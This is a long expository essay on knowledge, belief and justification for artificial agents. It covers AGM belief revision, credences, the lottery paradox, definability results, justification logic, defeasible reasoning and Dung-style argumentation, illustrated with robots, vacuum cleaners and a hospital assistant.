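Garrabrant's idea that knowledge gives an agent more options seems to contradict Flint's finding that an agent does well in fewer possible worlds as it accumulates knowledge. Flint noticed that this finding is in tension with the ordinary view that knowledge makes an agent more flexible. The sorting machine shows how Garrabrant's idea and Flint's finding can both be true.

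Suppose odd parcels should go left and even ones right. Without its sensor, the machine could carry out only LLLL and RRRR, and would sort two of the four parcels correctly. The sensor gives it two more policies, including LRLR, which sorts all four correctly. Now suppose somebody swaps an odd parcel for an even one after the machine has sensed the odd number and its arm has started moving left. The machine will push the even parcel the wrong way, though it would have sorted that parcel correctly if it had been there from the start. By Flint's test, this loss shows the machine had knowledge. A machine that always pushes left gets the even parcel wrong with or without the swap, so the swap causes no loss.

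Garrabrant considers everything the agent could do across all environments, before it has observed any of them. Flint considers an agent that has already made its observations and begun to act on them, and then changes the environment without the agent noticing. The machine has more options because it can respond to the number, but once it has responded, it succeeds in a narrower range of cases. Cartesian frames can represent both changes. For example, as a game of chess goes on, a player can no longer change her earlier moves, but her later moves can depend on her opponent's.

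The same distinction explains Flint's example of the newcomer who learns to use a search engine. She has lost no options, because she could still ignore its answers. If those answers were false, she would do worse because she has chosen a policy of trusting them.

The two accounts differ on some cases. The crew of the doomed ship could have steered by their map, so by Garrabrant's definition they know the shape of the coast, even though Flint's test detects no knowledge. Worn tyres can lower a go-kart's score in Flint's test without giving it any new fact to act on. Garrabrant's definition is closer to Flint's original worry, which was about what his vacuum cleaner could do with a theory of human psychology. But to apply the definition, Flint would have to say which policies are open to the machine. If they include whatever it would do with a different goal, a vacuum cleaner that now uses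 its theory only to avoid people's feet may already know enough to manipulate people. If they include only what its present program will make it do, it has a single policy and therefore knows everything by the definition.

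## Doing without knowledge: sets of beliefs and degrees of belief

Neither answer helps Flint decide what to do about his vacuum cleaner, and some people conclude that a theory of agents can do without knowledge. They have a strong argument. What an agent does next depends on its beliefs and its goal, whether or not those beliefs amount to knowledge. A builder moved the kitchen door in one of the flats, so at most one of the two identical vacuum cleaners knows where the door is. Both will still follow their maps and turn left, and their behavior will differ only once one of them reaches a wall where its map shows the door.

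An agent also cannot tell which of its own beliefs are knowledge, because a false belief seems as true to it as any other. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) includes a theorem that states this precisely. If "knows" is replaced with "believes" in any law of S5, the logic of knowledge, the result may be false of an agent, but an agent whose beliefs obey KD45, the logic of belief, always believes it. For example, factivity, the law that whatever is known is true, becomes "if I believe P, then P is true". This is not a law of belief, since believers are sometimes wrong, but every KD45 agent believes it about itself.

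On the view that an artificial agent can do without knowledge, it needs only beliefs and rules for changing them. One commenter in an online discussion of the Gettier problem thought that only irrational beings like humans need to separate belief from justification, and that an AI "would simply have degrees of belief" matching the strength of its justification. Another commenter doubted this because exact probabilistic reasoning takes too much computation. An older theory covers how to change beliefs that don't have degrees.

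### Changing a set of beliefs

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed what is still the core of this theory, now known by their initials as AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, so it again assumes logical omniscience. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this assumption by saying that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which is more than anyone actually believes.

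A belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion by a sentence p, written K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

In other words, the agent first stops believing the opposite of p and then adds p. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision:

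1. Closure: K * p contains everything that follows from it.
2. Success: K * p contains p.
3. Inclusion: K * p contains nothing that is not in K + p.
4. Vacuity: if K does not contain not-p, then K * p is the same as K + p.
5. Consistency: if p is consistent, so is K * p.
6. Extensionality: revising by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.

Suppose a maintenance robot has three beliefs about the corridor with a switch at each end:

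- (a) Switch A is up.
- (b) Switch B is down.
- (c) The lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions.

The robot's three beliefs imply that the lamp is on, but the robot then sees that the lamp is off. If it just added this to its belief set, the set would contain a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it would contain every sentence. By the Levi identity, the robot must first give up the belief that the lamp is on, which requires giving up at least one of the three beliefs. There are four possible situations in which the lamp is off.

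| Switch A | Switch B | Is (c) true? | Beliefs that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Yes | (b) |
| Down | Down | Yes | (a) |
| Up | Down | No | (c) |
| Down | Up | No | (a), (b) and (c) |

Applied to belief sets, a principle of minimal change does not rule out the last row. If we count equivalent sentences as one, the robot's belief set contains 128 propositions about the lamp and switches. AGM uses the largest parts of the set that do not imply that the lamp is on. There are four of these "remainders", one for each row, each containing 64 propositions. The remainder for the last row contains none of the three original beliefs but keeps others, such as the belief that switch A is up exactly when the lamp is on. Logic alone therefore does not even favour changing one belief over changing three. Gärdenfors (2009), in *Belief revision*, introduces the same problem with a database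 of four sentences, which imply that a swan caught in a trap is white. If the swan turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be removed, and logic does not determine which.

In AGM, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the contracted belief set contains only what they all have in common. If the robot selects just one remainder, it ends up with a definite opinion about everything in the corridor, for example that both switches are up. If it selects all four, it believes only that the lamp is off and what follows from that. A more sensible choice is to select the remainders for the first two rows. The robot then believes that the rule about the lamp still holds and that the switches are in the same position, but has no opinion about which switch it got wrong.

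Alchourrón and colleagues proved that operations of this kind are exactly those that satisfy the basic postulates for contraction. All three of the robot's options satisfy them, so the postulates do not single out the sensible one. Gärdenfors proposed that agents also rank their beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and give up the less entrenched ones first. A law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so it should usually be more entrenched. An agent that gives up p keeps a belief q when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. So the robot will keep the rule about the lamp if the rule is more entrenched than the belief that the lamp is on. But the ranking does not follow from logic. If the robot had just met an electrician in the corridor, it should perhaps give up the rule first.

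The most disputed postulate is Recovery, a condition on contraction. It requires that if an agent gives up p and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. He learns that the book is a novel, so he gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then tells him that she did have a child. By Recovery, he must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although his only source for this was the novel. This happens because his belief set also contained the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and the contraction did not remove it. Logicians have not yet found a plausible kind of contraction for belief sets that avoids Recovery.

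### Belief bases for finite agents

No machine can store every consequence of its beliefs, because there are infinitely many. It can store a belief base, a finite set of sentences that it holds independently of its other beliefs, and derive others when it needs them. A derived belief depends on the base, so the machine loses it if it gives up the sentences that supported it.

This solves both of the problems above. The robot's belief base contains only (a), (b) and (c). The largest parts of the base that do not imply that the lamp is on are the three pairs of these sentences, so the robot has no reason to consider giving up all three sentences. The reader of the novel has "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" in his base. Each implies that she had a child, so he has to give up both, and he regains neither when he learns that she had one.

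Two agents can have the same belief set but different bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief that the party will support the subsidy and the belief that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob now believes that she won't. AGM can represent this difference by giving them different selection functions. Abe and Bob would have given the same answers before the news, so a record of what a machine currently believes is not enough to predict what it will believe next.

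Bases also allow an agent to recover from a contradiction. If the hospital assistant stored both the old directory and an email announcing Dr Wynne's appointment, its base would imply that Dr Pires heads cardiology and that she does not. The only inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so it would not show which sentences caused the contradiction. The base would still contain two identifiable documents, and the assistant could drop the less trustworthy one, which might be the new one. AGM's Success postulate requires an agent to accept whatever it is told, which would be a bad rule for an assistant that might retrieve a forged page. Later theories let an agent reject an input that conflicts with beliefs it has better reason to keep.

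Gärdenfors acknowledged that real agents' beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. *Belief Revision*, which contrasts AGM with a theory implemented in an AI system called OSCAR, quotes his reply that belief sets are an idealisation for judging how rational a state of belief is. This is a reasonable defence of belief sets as a standard of rationality, but anyone building or examining a finite machine needs to know which of its beliefs support which others.

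### Degrees of belief

A ranking by entrenchment is a rough substitute for credences. An agent's credences are coherent if its credence in each situation is at least 0, these credences add up to 1, and its credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the situations where the proposition is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these rules with arguments about bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that someone is at home and 0.3 that nobody is. It would pay 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if someone is at home, and 30 pence for one worth £1 if nobody is. The two tickets would cost it £1.10, but together they are always worth exactly £1.

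When an agent learns that E is true, it should replace its credence in each proposition H with its earlier credence in H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

This is called conditioning. The vacuum cleaner's starting credences were 0.5 for someone home with the balcony door open, 0.3 for someone home with it shut, and 0.1 for each of the two situations with nobody home. If it detects that the door is open, its credence that someone is home rises from 0.8 to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If it detects that the door is shut, the credence falls to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

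Conditioning also handles the corridor, and it doesn't need a selection function. Suppose the robot initially has a credence of 0.99 in (a), 0.99 in (b) and 0.999 in (c), and treats possible errors in them as independent. When it sees that the lamp is off, its credences in the four rows of the table become about 0.476, 0.476, 0.047 and 0.000005. It now thinks it has almost certainly misjudged one of the switches, and can practically ignore the possibility that all three beliefs were wrong.

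But if the robot had been certain of all three, it would have had a credence of 0 that the lamp was off, and the formula would have required dividing by zero. Conditioning also never lowers a credence of 1. An agent that relies on conditioning alone must therefore avoid giving a credence of 0 or 1 to anything it might need to reconsider. AGM does cover the case in which an agent learns something it had completely ruled out.

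An agent still needs starting credences, even when it has no evidence to base them on. A vacuum cleaner in a new flat has no evidence about whether anyone is at home. If it divides its credence equally between "nobody" and "somebody", its credence in "somebody" is 1/2. If it divides its credence equally between "nobody", "one person" and "several people", its credence in "somebody" is 2/3. One response is to represent its beliefs by a set of probability functions, which might include every function that gives "somebody is at home" a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. The agent conditions each function separately on what it learns. It prefers one action to another if every function in the set gives that action a higher expected value. If the functions rank the actions differently, its beliefs do not determine which action is better.

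This represents ignorance more honestly, but it has odd consequences. If the set includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1, a piece of evidence that favours "somebody" by ten to one shifts each function, yet the shifted functions still cover the whole range. The agent learns nothing about how likely it is that someone is at home. Evidence can even make it less definite. Suppose every function gives a fair coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whatever the state of the flat, and the agent then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if somebody is at home. For a function that gave "somebody" the probability x, the probability of heads is now

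(x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x.

So the agent's credence in heads, which was exactly 1/2, now spans the same range as its credence that somebody is at home. Defenders accept this because the coin's result now depends entirely on whether somebody is at home, and the agent has almost no evidence about that.

The commenter's objection about computation is also serious. An agent with opinions about 300 yes-or-no questions has to distribute its credence over 2³⁰⁰ situations, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so practical systems have to approximate. An agent with coherent credences is also logically omniscient, since it gives a credence of 1 to every mathematical truth, such as that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Logical induction, described later, allows an agent to be uncertain about mathematics.

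### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Treating outright belief as credence above some threshold does not make the two theories describe the same beliefs, as a fair lottery shows. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. The agent's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so it believes that each ticket will lose. It also believes that one ticket will win, so these 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

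Raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold t below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets raises the same problem. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the paradox, but the agent must then be certain of everything it believes, so it loses nearly all its beliefs about the world.

Henry Kyburg, who first described the lottery paradox in 1961, concluded that someone can reasonably believe each of many things without believing all of them together. David Makinson gave a similar example in 1965, in which an author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain a mistake. If a hospital assistant gives 1,000 answers, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. Kyburg's solution fits such cases, but an agent's beliefs then no longer form a belief set,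 so the AGM theory does not apply to them.

Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a more demanding link between credence and belief. Roughly, an agent's beliefs are the consequences of one proposition, B, whose probability would stay above 1/2 if the agent learned anything consistent with B. Suppose that, in a fair lottery, B ruled out a win for ticket 7 but not for ticket 8. If the agent learned that one of these two tickets had won, the probability of B would fall to exactly 1/2. B therefore cannot rule out any ticket, and the agent does not believe that ticket 7 will lose. But if the agent considers only whether ticket 7 will win, and does not distinguish among the other tickets, B can be "ticket 7 loses", and the agent does believe it. On this theory, what an agent believes depends on how finely it divides the possibilities.

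One can also abandon outright belief and describe the agent only by its credences, which removes the lottery paradox. However, credences and beliefs can be wrong in different ways. If ticket 7 wins, someone who believed it would lose was mistaken, but someone who only had a credence of 0.999 that it would lose was not, since that was its chance of losing. An investigator looking for a system's errors would have to decide which credences count as commitments that can be wrong.

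### What an agent without knowledge would lack

Williamson's main reply to the claim that belief is enough uses the example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, at growing risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. Suppose he had instead truly believed this, but only because someone had told him, wrongly, that the diamond was under the bed. He would have looked there and probably left. Knowledge explains his persistence better than true belief does.

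A belief base can capture much of this difference. The burglar who leaves had derived his belief from the sentence about the bed, and gave up both together. Likewise, the hospital assistant in the Gettier case derived its answer about the third floor from the sentence that Dr Pires heads cardiology, and would drop that answer on learning that she no longer does. So a theory of agents can represent how fragile a belief is without using the word "knowledge". Williamson could reply that the details will differ in every case, and that knowledge is what the persistent believers usually have in common.

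An agent that conditions on E gives E a credence of 1, but the theory does not specify when it may do so. If glare made the vacuum cleaner's camera register an open door that was really shut, the formula would work in the same way. Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what the person knows answers that question, but it reintroduces knowledge. Richard Jeffrey's rule allows the evidence to be uncertain. If a doubtful glimpse raises the vacuum cleaner's credence that the door is open to 0.9, its credence that someone is home becomes 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.825. However, the rule does not determine whether 0.9 was the right response to the glimpse.

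### Three senses of "definable"

If knowledge could be defined in terms of belief, nothing would be lost, since anyone who needed the concept could reconstruct it. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, studied whether this is possible for an agent whose beliefs obey KD45. They assume that the agent believes everything it knows, and that whenever it believes something, it knows that it believes it. "Definable" could then mean any of the following:

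1. Explicitly defined: the logic includes a theorem of the form "K P if and only if D", where D does not mention knowledge.
2. Implicitly defined: the agent's beliefs leave only one possibility for its knowledge. Any two models with the same situations, the same facts and the same beliefs also agree on what the agent knows.
3. Reducible: if we add a definition "K P if and only if D" to the logic of belief, all the laws of knowledge follow, but no new laws of belief do.

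Reducibility comes closest to what philosophers have looked for. Someone who defines knowledge as justified true belief expects the laws of knowledge to follow from the definition. In ordinary first-order logic, everything implicitly defined is also explicitly defined. A companion paper, Halpern (2009), shows that this fails for operators such as "knows" and "believes". Such an operator is explicitly defined exactly when it is both implicitly defined and reducible.

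The results depend on which laws knowledge obeys. S4.4, a logic between S4 and S5, restricts negative introspection to truths. If P is true and the agent does not know P, then the agent knows that it does not know P.

| Logic of knowledge | Reducible to belief? | Implicitly defined by belief? | Explicitly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | No | Yes | No |
| S4.4 or weaker, including S4 | Yes, as true belief | No | No |

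The proof that S5 knowledge has no explicit definition uses a model with three situations and a single basic proposition, P.

| Situation | Is P true? | Situations the agent treats as possible | Situations it cannot tell from the actual one | Believes P? | Knows P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 and 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | 2 | 2 and 3 | Yes | No |

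In situations 1 and 2, P is true and the agent believes P, believes that it believes P, and so on. Every sentence built from P, the logical connectives and "believes" has the same truth value in both situations. But the agent knows P only in situation 1, because in situation 2 it cannot rule out situation 3, where its belief is false. So no such sentence is equivalent to "the agent knows P". Any weaker logic also allows this model, so the proof covers S4.4 and S4 too.

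The same model shows why S5 knowledge is nevertheless implicitly defined. Halpern and colleagues prove that two situations are indistinguishable to the agent exactly when there is some situation that it treats as possible in both. In KD45, this means the agent has the same beliefs in both. So an S5 agent knows P if and only if P is true in every possible situation in which it has the beliefs it actually has. This is the definition from epistemic logic, with the agent's beliefs as its local state. It can be stated in English but not in the logic of belief, because no sentence of that logic can compare the agent's actual beliefs with its beliefs in other situations. *Parametric Constructive Kripke-Semantics for Standard Multi-Agent Belief and Knowledge* (2012) similarly uses set theory to construct S5 knowledge from belief, as accurate belief.

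The definition "the agent knows P if and only if P is true and the agent believes P" implies every law of S4.4 and weaker logics. It does not imply the full negative introspection of S5, because an agent that falsely believes P also believes that it knows P. If we required true belief to obey negative introspection anyway, the agent could have no false beliefs, and its knowledge and belief would coincide.

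Halpern and colleagues take the reduction to mean that S4.4 and weaker logics miss the difference between knowledge and true belief, and so are poor candidates for the true logic of knowledge. That seems too harsh, because they also show that belief does not implicitly define knowledge in these logics. The same axioms therefore also allow interpretations on which knowledge requires more than true belief. The axioms of a weak logic leave open whether it does, as does the truth condition on its own.

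### Belief defined from knowledge

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, relates the two notions in the opposite direction. He has in mind a strong kind of belief, subjective certainty, so he assumes that anyone who believes P also believes that they know P. On this understanding, someone who thinks that ticket 7 will very probably lose does not yet believe that it will, because she doesn't believe that she knows it. He also assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent, that it believes whatever it knows, and that it knows what it believes and what it doesn't. It follows that

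B P if and only if not K (not K P).

In other words, an agent believes P exactly when it does not know that it doesn't know P. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a short proof. Suppose the agent believes P. It then believes that it knows P, so by consistency it does not believe that it doesn't know P, and therefore does not know that it doesn't know P. Conversely, suppose the agent does not believe P. It then knows that it does not believe P. Since knowing P requires believing P, it also knows that it does not know P.

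Stalnaker's axioms make knowledge obey S4.2, a logic between S4 and S4.4, while belief obeys exactly KD45. Knowledge in this system is more than true belief, because in some of its models the agent has a true belief that P without knowing P. Stalnaker has to reject negative introspection for knowledge, the S5 principle that an agent that does not know P always knows that it doesn't. With that principle, "not K (not K P)", his definition of belief, would mean the same as "K P". Belief would then be the same as knowledge, and the thermometer could never believe anything false. His definition therefore cannot use S5 knowledge, the notion from epistemic logic that engineers apply to machines.

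*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* keeps S5 knowledge, adds a measure of how plausible each situation is, and derives belief from the two together. If a thermometer's designer treats jams as possible but implausible, the thermometer can believe that its reading is accurate without knowing it, and that belief may be false.

The assumption that a believer takes herself to know has attracted criticism. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that Stalnaker's principles are plausible only because they conflate what an agent knows from the evidence it has with what it could come to know from evidence it has yet to find. It proposes defining belief in terms of both knowledge and knowability. Stalnaker's formula also becomes less attractive if an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, as Williamson argues. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality,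 and Introspection* shows that if we define belief by the formula in that case, an agent can believe P and believe Q without believing their conjunction. This resembles the lottery case, but the paper also shows that these beliefs cannot be interpreted as probabilities above a threshold.

### Definitions that use more than belief and truth

The theorems of Halpern and colleagues cover only definitions in a language limited to basic facts, logical connectives and an agent's outright beliefs. They do not apply to credences, to the requirement that the fact cause the belief, or to the safety condition, which refers to nearby situations. They also cannot replace Zagzebski's argument, which concerns luck rather than which laws follow from which.

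Halpern and colleagues give one result about justification. Suppose we add an operator J, "the agent is justified in believing that", whose laws are no stronger than those of S5. If no law connects J with belief, S5 knowledge is not reducible to belief and justification together. If J instead obeys all the laws of S5 and has the same links with belief that knowledge has, the reduction is trivial, because we can define knowledge as J. But J is then just knowledge under another name, since nobody could be justified in believing a falsehood. A useful definition would need laws that connect justification with belief and still allow justified beliefs to be false. Halpern and colleagues leave open whether any logic of justification provides such laws.

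## Justification as a reason that can be stated and checked

Whether such laws exist depends on what justification is. On one long-standing view, a belief is justified if the agent has a reason for it that somebody else could inspect. People usually defend their claims to knowledge this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) gives the example of someone who claims to know that Abraham Lincoln was tall. If asked how he knows, he will mention books he has read and photographs of Lincoln next to other people, rather than answer that Lincoln was tall in every situation compatible with his knowledge.

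Stated reasons also help people who rely on machines. A nurse can do little with only the hospital assistant's credence of 0.98 in its answer about the third floor. If the assistant names the staff directory as its source, she can check the directory's date.

### A logic with names for reasons

Epistemic logic uses a single symbol, K, for everything an agent knows. Justification logic replaces it with names for particular reasons, and the formula t : F means that t is a reason for F. Sergei Artemov published the first such system, the Logic of Proofs, in 1995. In that system, the reasons were mathematical proofs, and logicians later extended the approach to other kinds of reason.

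The most important rule, application, describes how reasons combine. If s : (if F then G) and t : F, then s·t : G. The hospital assistant's answer needs three reasons:

- d : Dr Pires heads cardiology. (The reason is the directory.)
- m : Dr Pires works on the third floor. (The reason is the room plan.)
- a : If Dr Pires heads cardiology, then if she works on the third floor, the head of cardiology works on the third floor. (The reason is logic.)

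Applying the rule to a and d gives a·d, a reason to believe that if Dr Pires works on the third floor, so does the head of cardiology. Applying it again gives (a·d)·m, a reason to believe that the head of cardiology works on the third floor. The name (a·d)·m records how the assistant reached its answer, so a reader can see that the answer depends on the directory.

The constant a stands for a reason that the logic does not analyse further. A modeller lists the axioms that the agent accepts for such reasons. If the list is empty, the agent is a complete sceptic, who can conclude only that t would be a reason for F if certain other things were reasons for other claims. If the list includes every axiom and a reason for each entry, then every theorem of the logic has a reason whose structure follows that of its proof.

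This helps with logical omniscience. Fermat's Last Theorem and "0 = 0" are true in exactly the same situations, so epistemic logic cannot represent an agent that knows one and not the other. But a proof of "0 = 0" is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Likewise, the thermometer has no reason to believe that 8,633 is 89 times 97 unless it has something equivalent to carrying out the multiplication. Since long proofs have long names, a modeller could limit an agent's reasons to those short enough for it to have constructed, though the logic does not determine the maximum length.

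The basic system allows reasons for false claims, such as the directory's entry for Dr Pires. A further axiom, factivity, excludes them: if t : F, then F. Logicians adopt it to describe the reasons that lead to knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that factivity alone is not enough for knowledge, because of Gettier cases. The assistant's conclusion is true, so checking only the conclusion would miss the fault, which is that d supports a false claim. We can exclude this case by requiring every reason that goes into the final one to be factive, but that is a more exact form of the old ban on false premises. The ban again fails for James, whose only reason to believe there is a dog in the field is what he sees.

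### The red barn

Named reasons work better for Kripke's version of the barn example, in which Henry sees a red barn, the only real barn in a county of green façades. Many people judge that he knows there is a red barn in front of him but does not know there is a barn. These verdicts contradict each other in epistemic logic, because Henry also knows that if there is a red barn, there is a barn, and the principle of closure then implies that he knows there is a barn.

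Let B be "there is a barn in front of Henry" and R be "the thing in front of Henry is red". Henry has these reasons:

1. u : B. (It looks like a barn.)
2. v : (B and R). (It looks like a red barn.)
3. a : (if B and R, then B). (This is a truth of logic.)
4. a·v : B. (This follows from 2 and 3 by application.)

In the story, the reasons in lines 2 and 3 give Henry knowledge and the reason in line 1 does not. Closure requires only that he know B for the reason a·v, not that he also know it for the reason u. So he can know there is a barn because he has seen a red one, while his belief based on the barn shape alone remains only a belief. We could not state both facts with only one symbol for knowledge.

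The solution assumes that v gives knowledge and u does not. Justification logic describes how reasons combine, but not what makes something a reason for a particular claim. Someone who thinks Henry was just as lucky to see a red barn as to see a barn will deny that v gives him knowledge, and the logic cannot settle that dispute. It does show that we can accept the usual verdicts without giving up closure. It also suggests that it is better to ask about each of a machine's reasons separately, because a machine may hold one belief for two reasons, only one of which is good.

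### Reasons that new information can defeat

Many justification logics have a second rule, called sum. If s is a reason for F, then so is s + t, for any t. The usual comparison is with two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one contains sufficient evidence for a claim, so does the pair. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses similar operations to describe understanding why something is so, but grades a sum lower than the explanations it combines. For example, if a forest fire might have been caused by lightning or arson, the sum of the two explanations does not specify which one applies.

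The sum rule holds for proofs, since no new information can make a valid proof invalid. It fails for the directory, which is a good reason to believe that Dr Pires heads cardiology when taken alone, but not when combined with an email announcing her successor. Philosophers call such reasons defeasible, and they call the information that removes their support a defeater. John Pollock, who developed the best-known theory of defeaters, thought that any sophisticated thinker in a somewhat unpredictable world needs defeasible reasons.

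One of Pollock's examples explains why the assistant was justified in trusting an old directory. Someone in a courtyard looks at one clock tower and then turns to another to see whether the clocks agree. She has to assume that the first clock has not changed much while she turned. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock argues that people could not have learned from experience that things are generally stable, because they would have had to recognise the same objects at different times, which already relies on the assumption that most of their features last. He concludes that reasoning must start with a defeasible presumption that what was true a moment ago is still true.

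Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If every swan you have seen was white, you have a reason to think all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells you that some are not, his report is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a reliable friend, Simon, tells you that Herbert is incompetent, you should stop relying on Herbert's report. But Simon has given you no reason to doubt that Herbert made the report, or to think that what Herbert said is false. The email about Dr Wynne rebuts the directory's entry, while a note that nobody has updated the directory since March undercuts it.

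Pollock recommends believing neither conclusion when two reasons rebut each other and nothing favours either. If one reliable person says it is raining and another says it is not, you should have no opinion about whether it is raining. He treats the lottery the same way. The odds are a reason to think that ticket 7 will lose. But there are equally good reasons to think that each of the other tickets will lose, and since one ticket must win, together they are a reason to think that ticket 7 will win. The agent should therefore not believe of any ticket that it will lose, although it can believe that each very probably will. The same reasoning seems too strict for Makinson's author, who believes that her book contains a mistake. She would be unable to believe anything she wrote, so the theory needs some way to distinguish her case from the lottery.

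### Three arguments about the head of cardiology

Working out what to believe becomes harder when defeaters have defeaters of their own. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a general method that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which of them attack which others. Suppose the assistant has three arguments:

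- A: The directory lists Dr Pires, so Dr Pires heads cardiology.
- B: An email announces Dr Wynne's appointment, so Dr Wynne heads cardiology and Dr Pires does not.
- C: The hospital's security team has warned that the email is forged, so nobody should rely on it.

A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if each of its attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set. A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it.

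| Set | Conflict-free? | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | Yes | It has no members to defend |
| A | Yes | Yes | A attacks its only attacker, B |
| B | Yes | No | Nothing in the set attacks C |
| C | Yes | Yes | Nothing attacks C |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | Both A and C attack B |
| Any other set | No | No | It contains B together with A or C |

The largest admissible set consists of A and C, so the assistant should believe that Dr Pires heads cardiology. A cautious agent can find this set step by step. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which is only C. It then accepts A, because C defends it, and stops when there is nothing more to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

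Without the security warning, {A} and {B} would both be admissible, and neither could be enlarged. Dung calls such sets preferred extensions. A bold agent could choose either, but a cautious agent would believe neither, because the grounded extension would be empty. This agrees with Pollock's advice about the weather. Dung shows that an early version of Pollock's theory and several other theories of defeasible reasoning are special cases of his own.

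In the hospital, however, Dr Wynne really has taken over, so the email is genuine and the warning is a mistake. By this method, the assistant should still believe the old directory. Justified beliefs can be false, so this is not an objection to the method as an account of justification. But the result depends entirely on the list of attacks, and Dung's theory does not help decide which attacks belong on it. If the assistant counted a newer document as stronger than an older one, B would attack A, but A would not attack B. Without C, the assistant would then accept the email.

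The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes a logic of default reasons that combines this kind of reasoning with named reasons. The logic starts from a justification logic with factive reasons and adds rules for drawing conclusions by default. It includes a procedure for deciding whether to accept t as a reason for F.

### Evidence that no other evidence defeats

Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit introduced evidence models, which represent each piece of evidence as the set of situations compatible with it, so conflicts between reasons follow from the reasons' content. *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022) uses such models to define both justified belief and knowledge.

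An agent can combine pieces of evidence that are consistent with each other, and the combination allows only the situations that every piece allows. In the simplest case, an argument for P is a piece of evidence, or a combination of pieces, that allows only situations where P is true. An argument can also consist of several alternatives, each of which supports P. An argument is a justification if it is consistent with every piece of evidence the agent has and with every consistent combination of those pieces. The agent believes P if it has a justification for P, and knows P if it has a correct one, meaning that it allows the actual situation.

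Four situations are enough for the hospital example. The last of them is the actual one.

| Head of cardiology | Head's floor | Directory | Room plan | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Pires | Second | Allows | Rules out | Rules out |
| Dr Pires | Third | Allows | Allows | Rules out |
| Dr Wynne | Second | Rules out | Allows | Allows |
| Dr Wynne | Third | Rules out | Allows | Allows |

Suppose the assistant has only the directory and the room plan. Together they rule out every row except the second, so they form an argument that the head of cardiology works on the third floor. Nothing in the assistant's evidence conflicts with that argument, so the belief is justified. But the actual situation is the fourth row, which the argument rules out. No other argument from this evidence supports the third floor, because the directory alone and the plan alone each leave the second floor open. The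 assistant therefore has a true, justified belief without knowledge, which is the right verdict on a Gettier case.

Before Dr Wynne took over, the actual situation was the one in the second row, and the assistant did know the answer. It had the same evidence then as it had afterwards, so this kind of knowledge does not require an agent to rule out every situation in which it would be wrong. In this respect it is closer to ordinary knowledge than the definition from epistemic logic is.

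If the assistant then receives the email, its argument for the third floor conflicts with some of its evidence and no longer justifies anything. The assistant now has no belief about the floor or who heads the department. It still accepts the room plan, because the plan is compatible with everything else. This seems sensible, but the result would be the same if Dr Pires were still in charge and the email were forged, in which case worthless evidence would have destroyed knowledge.

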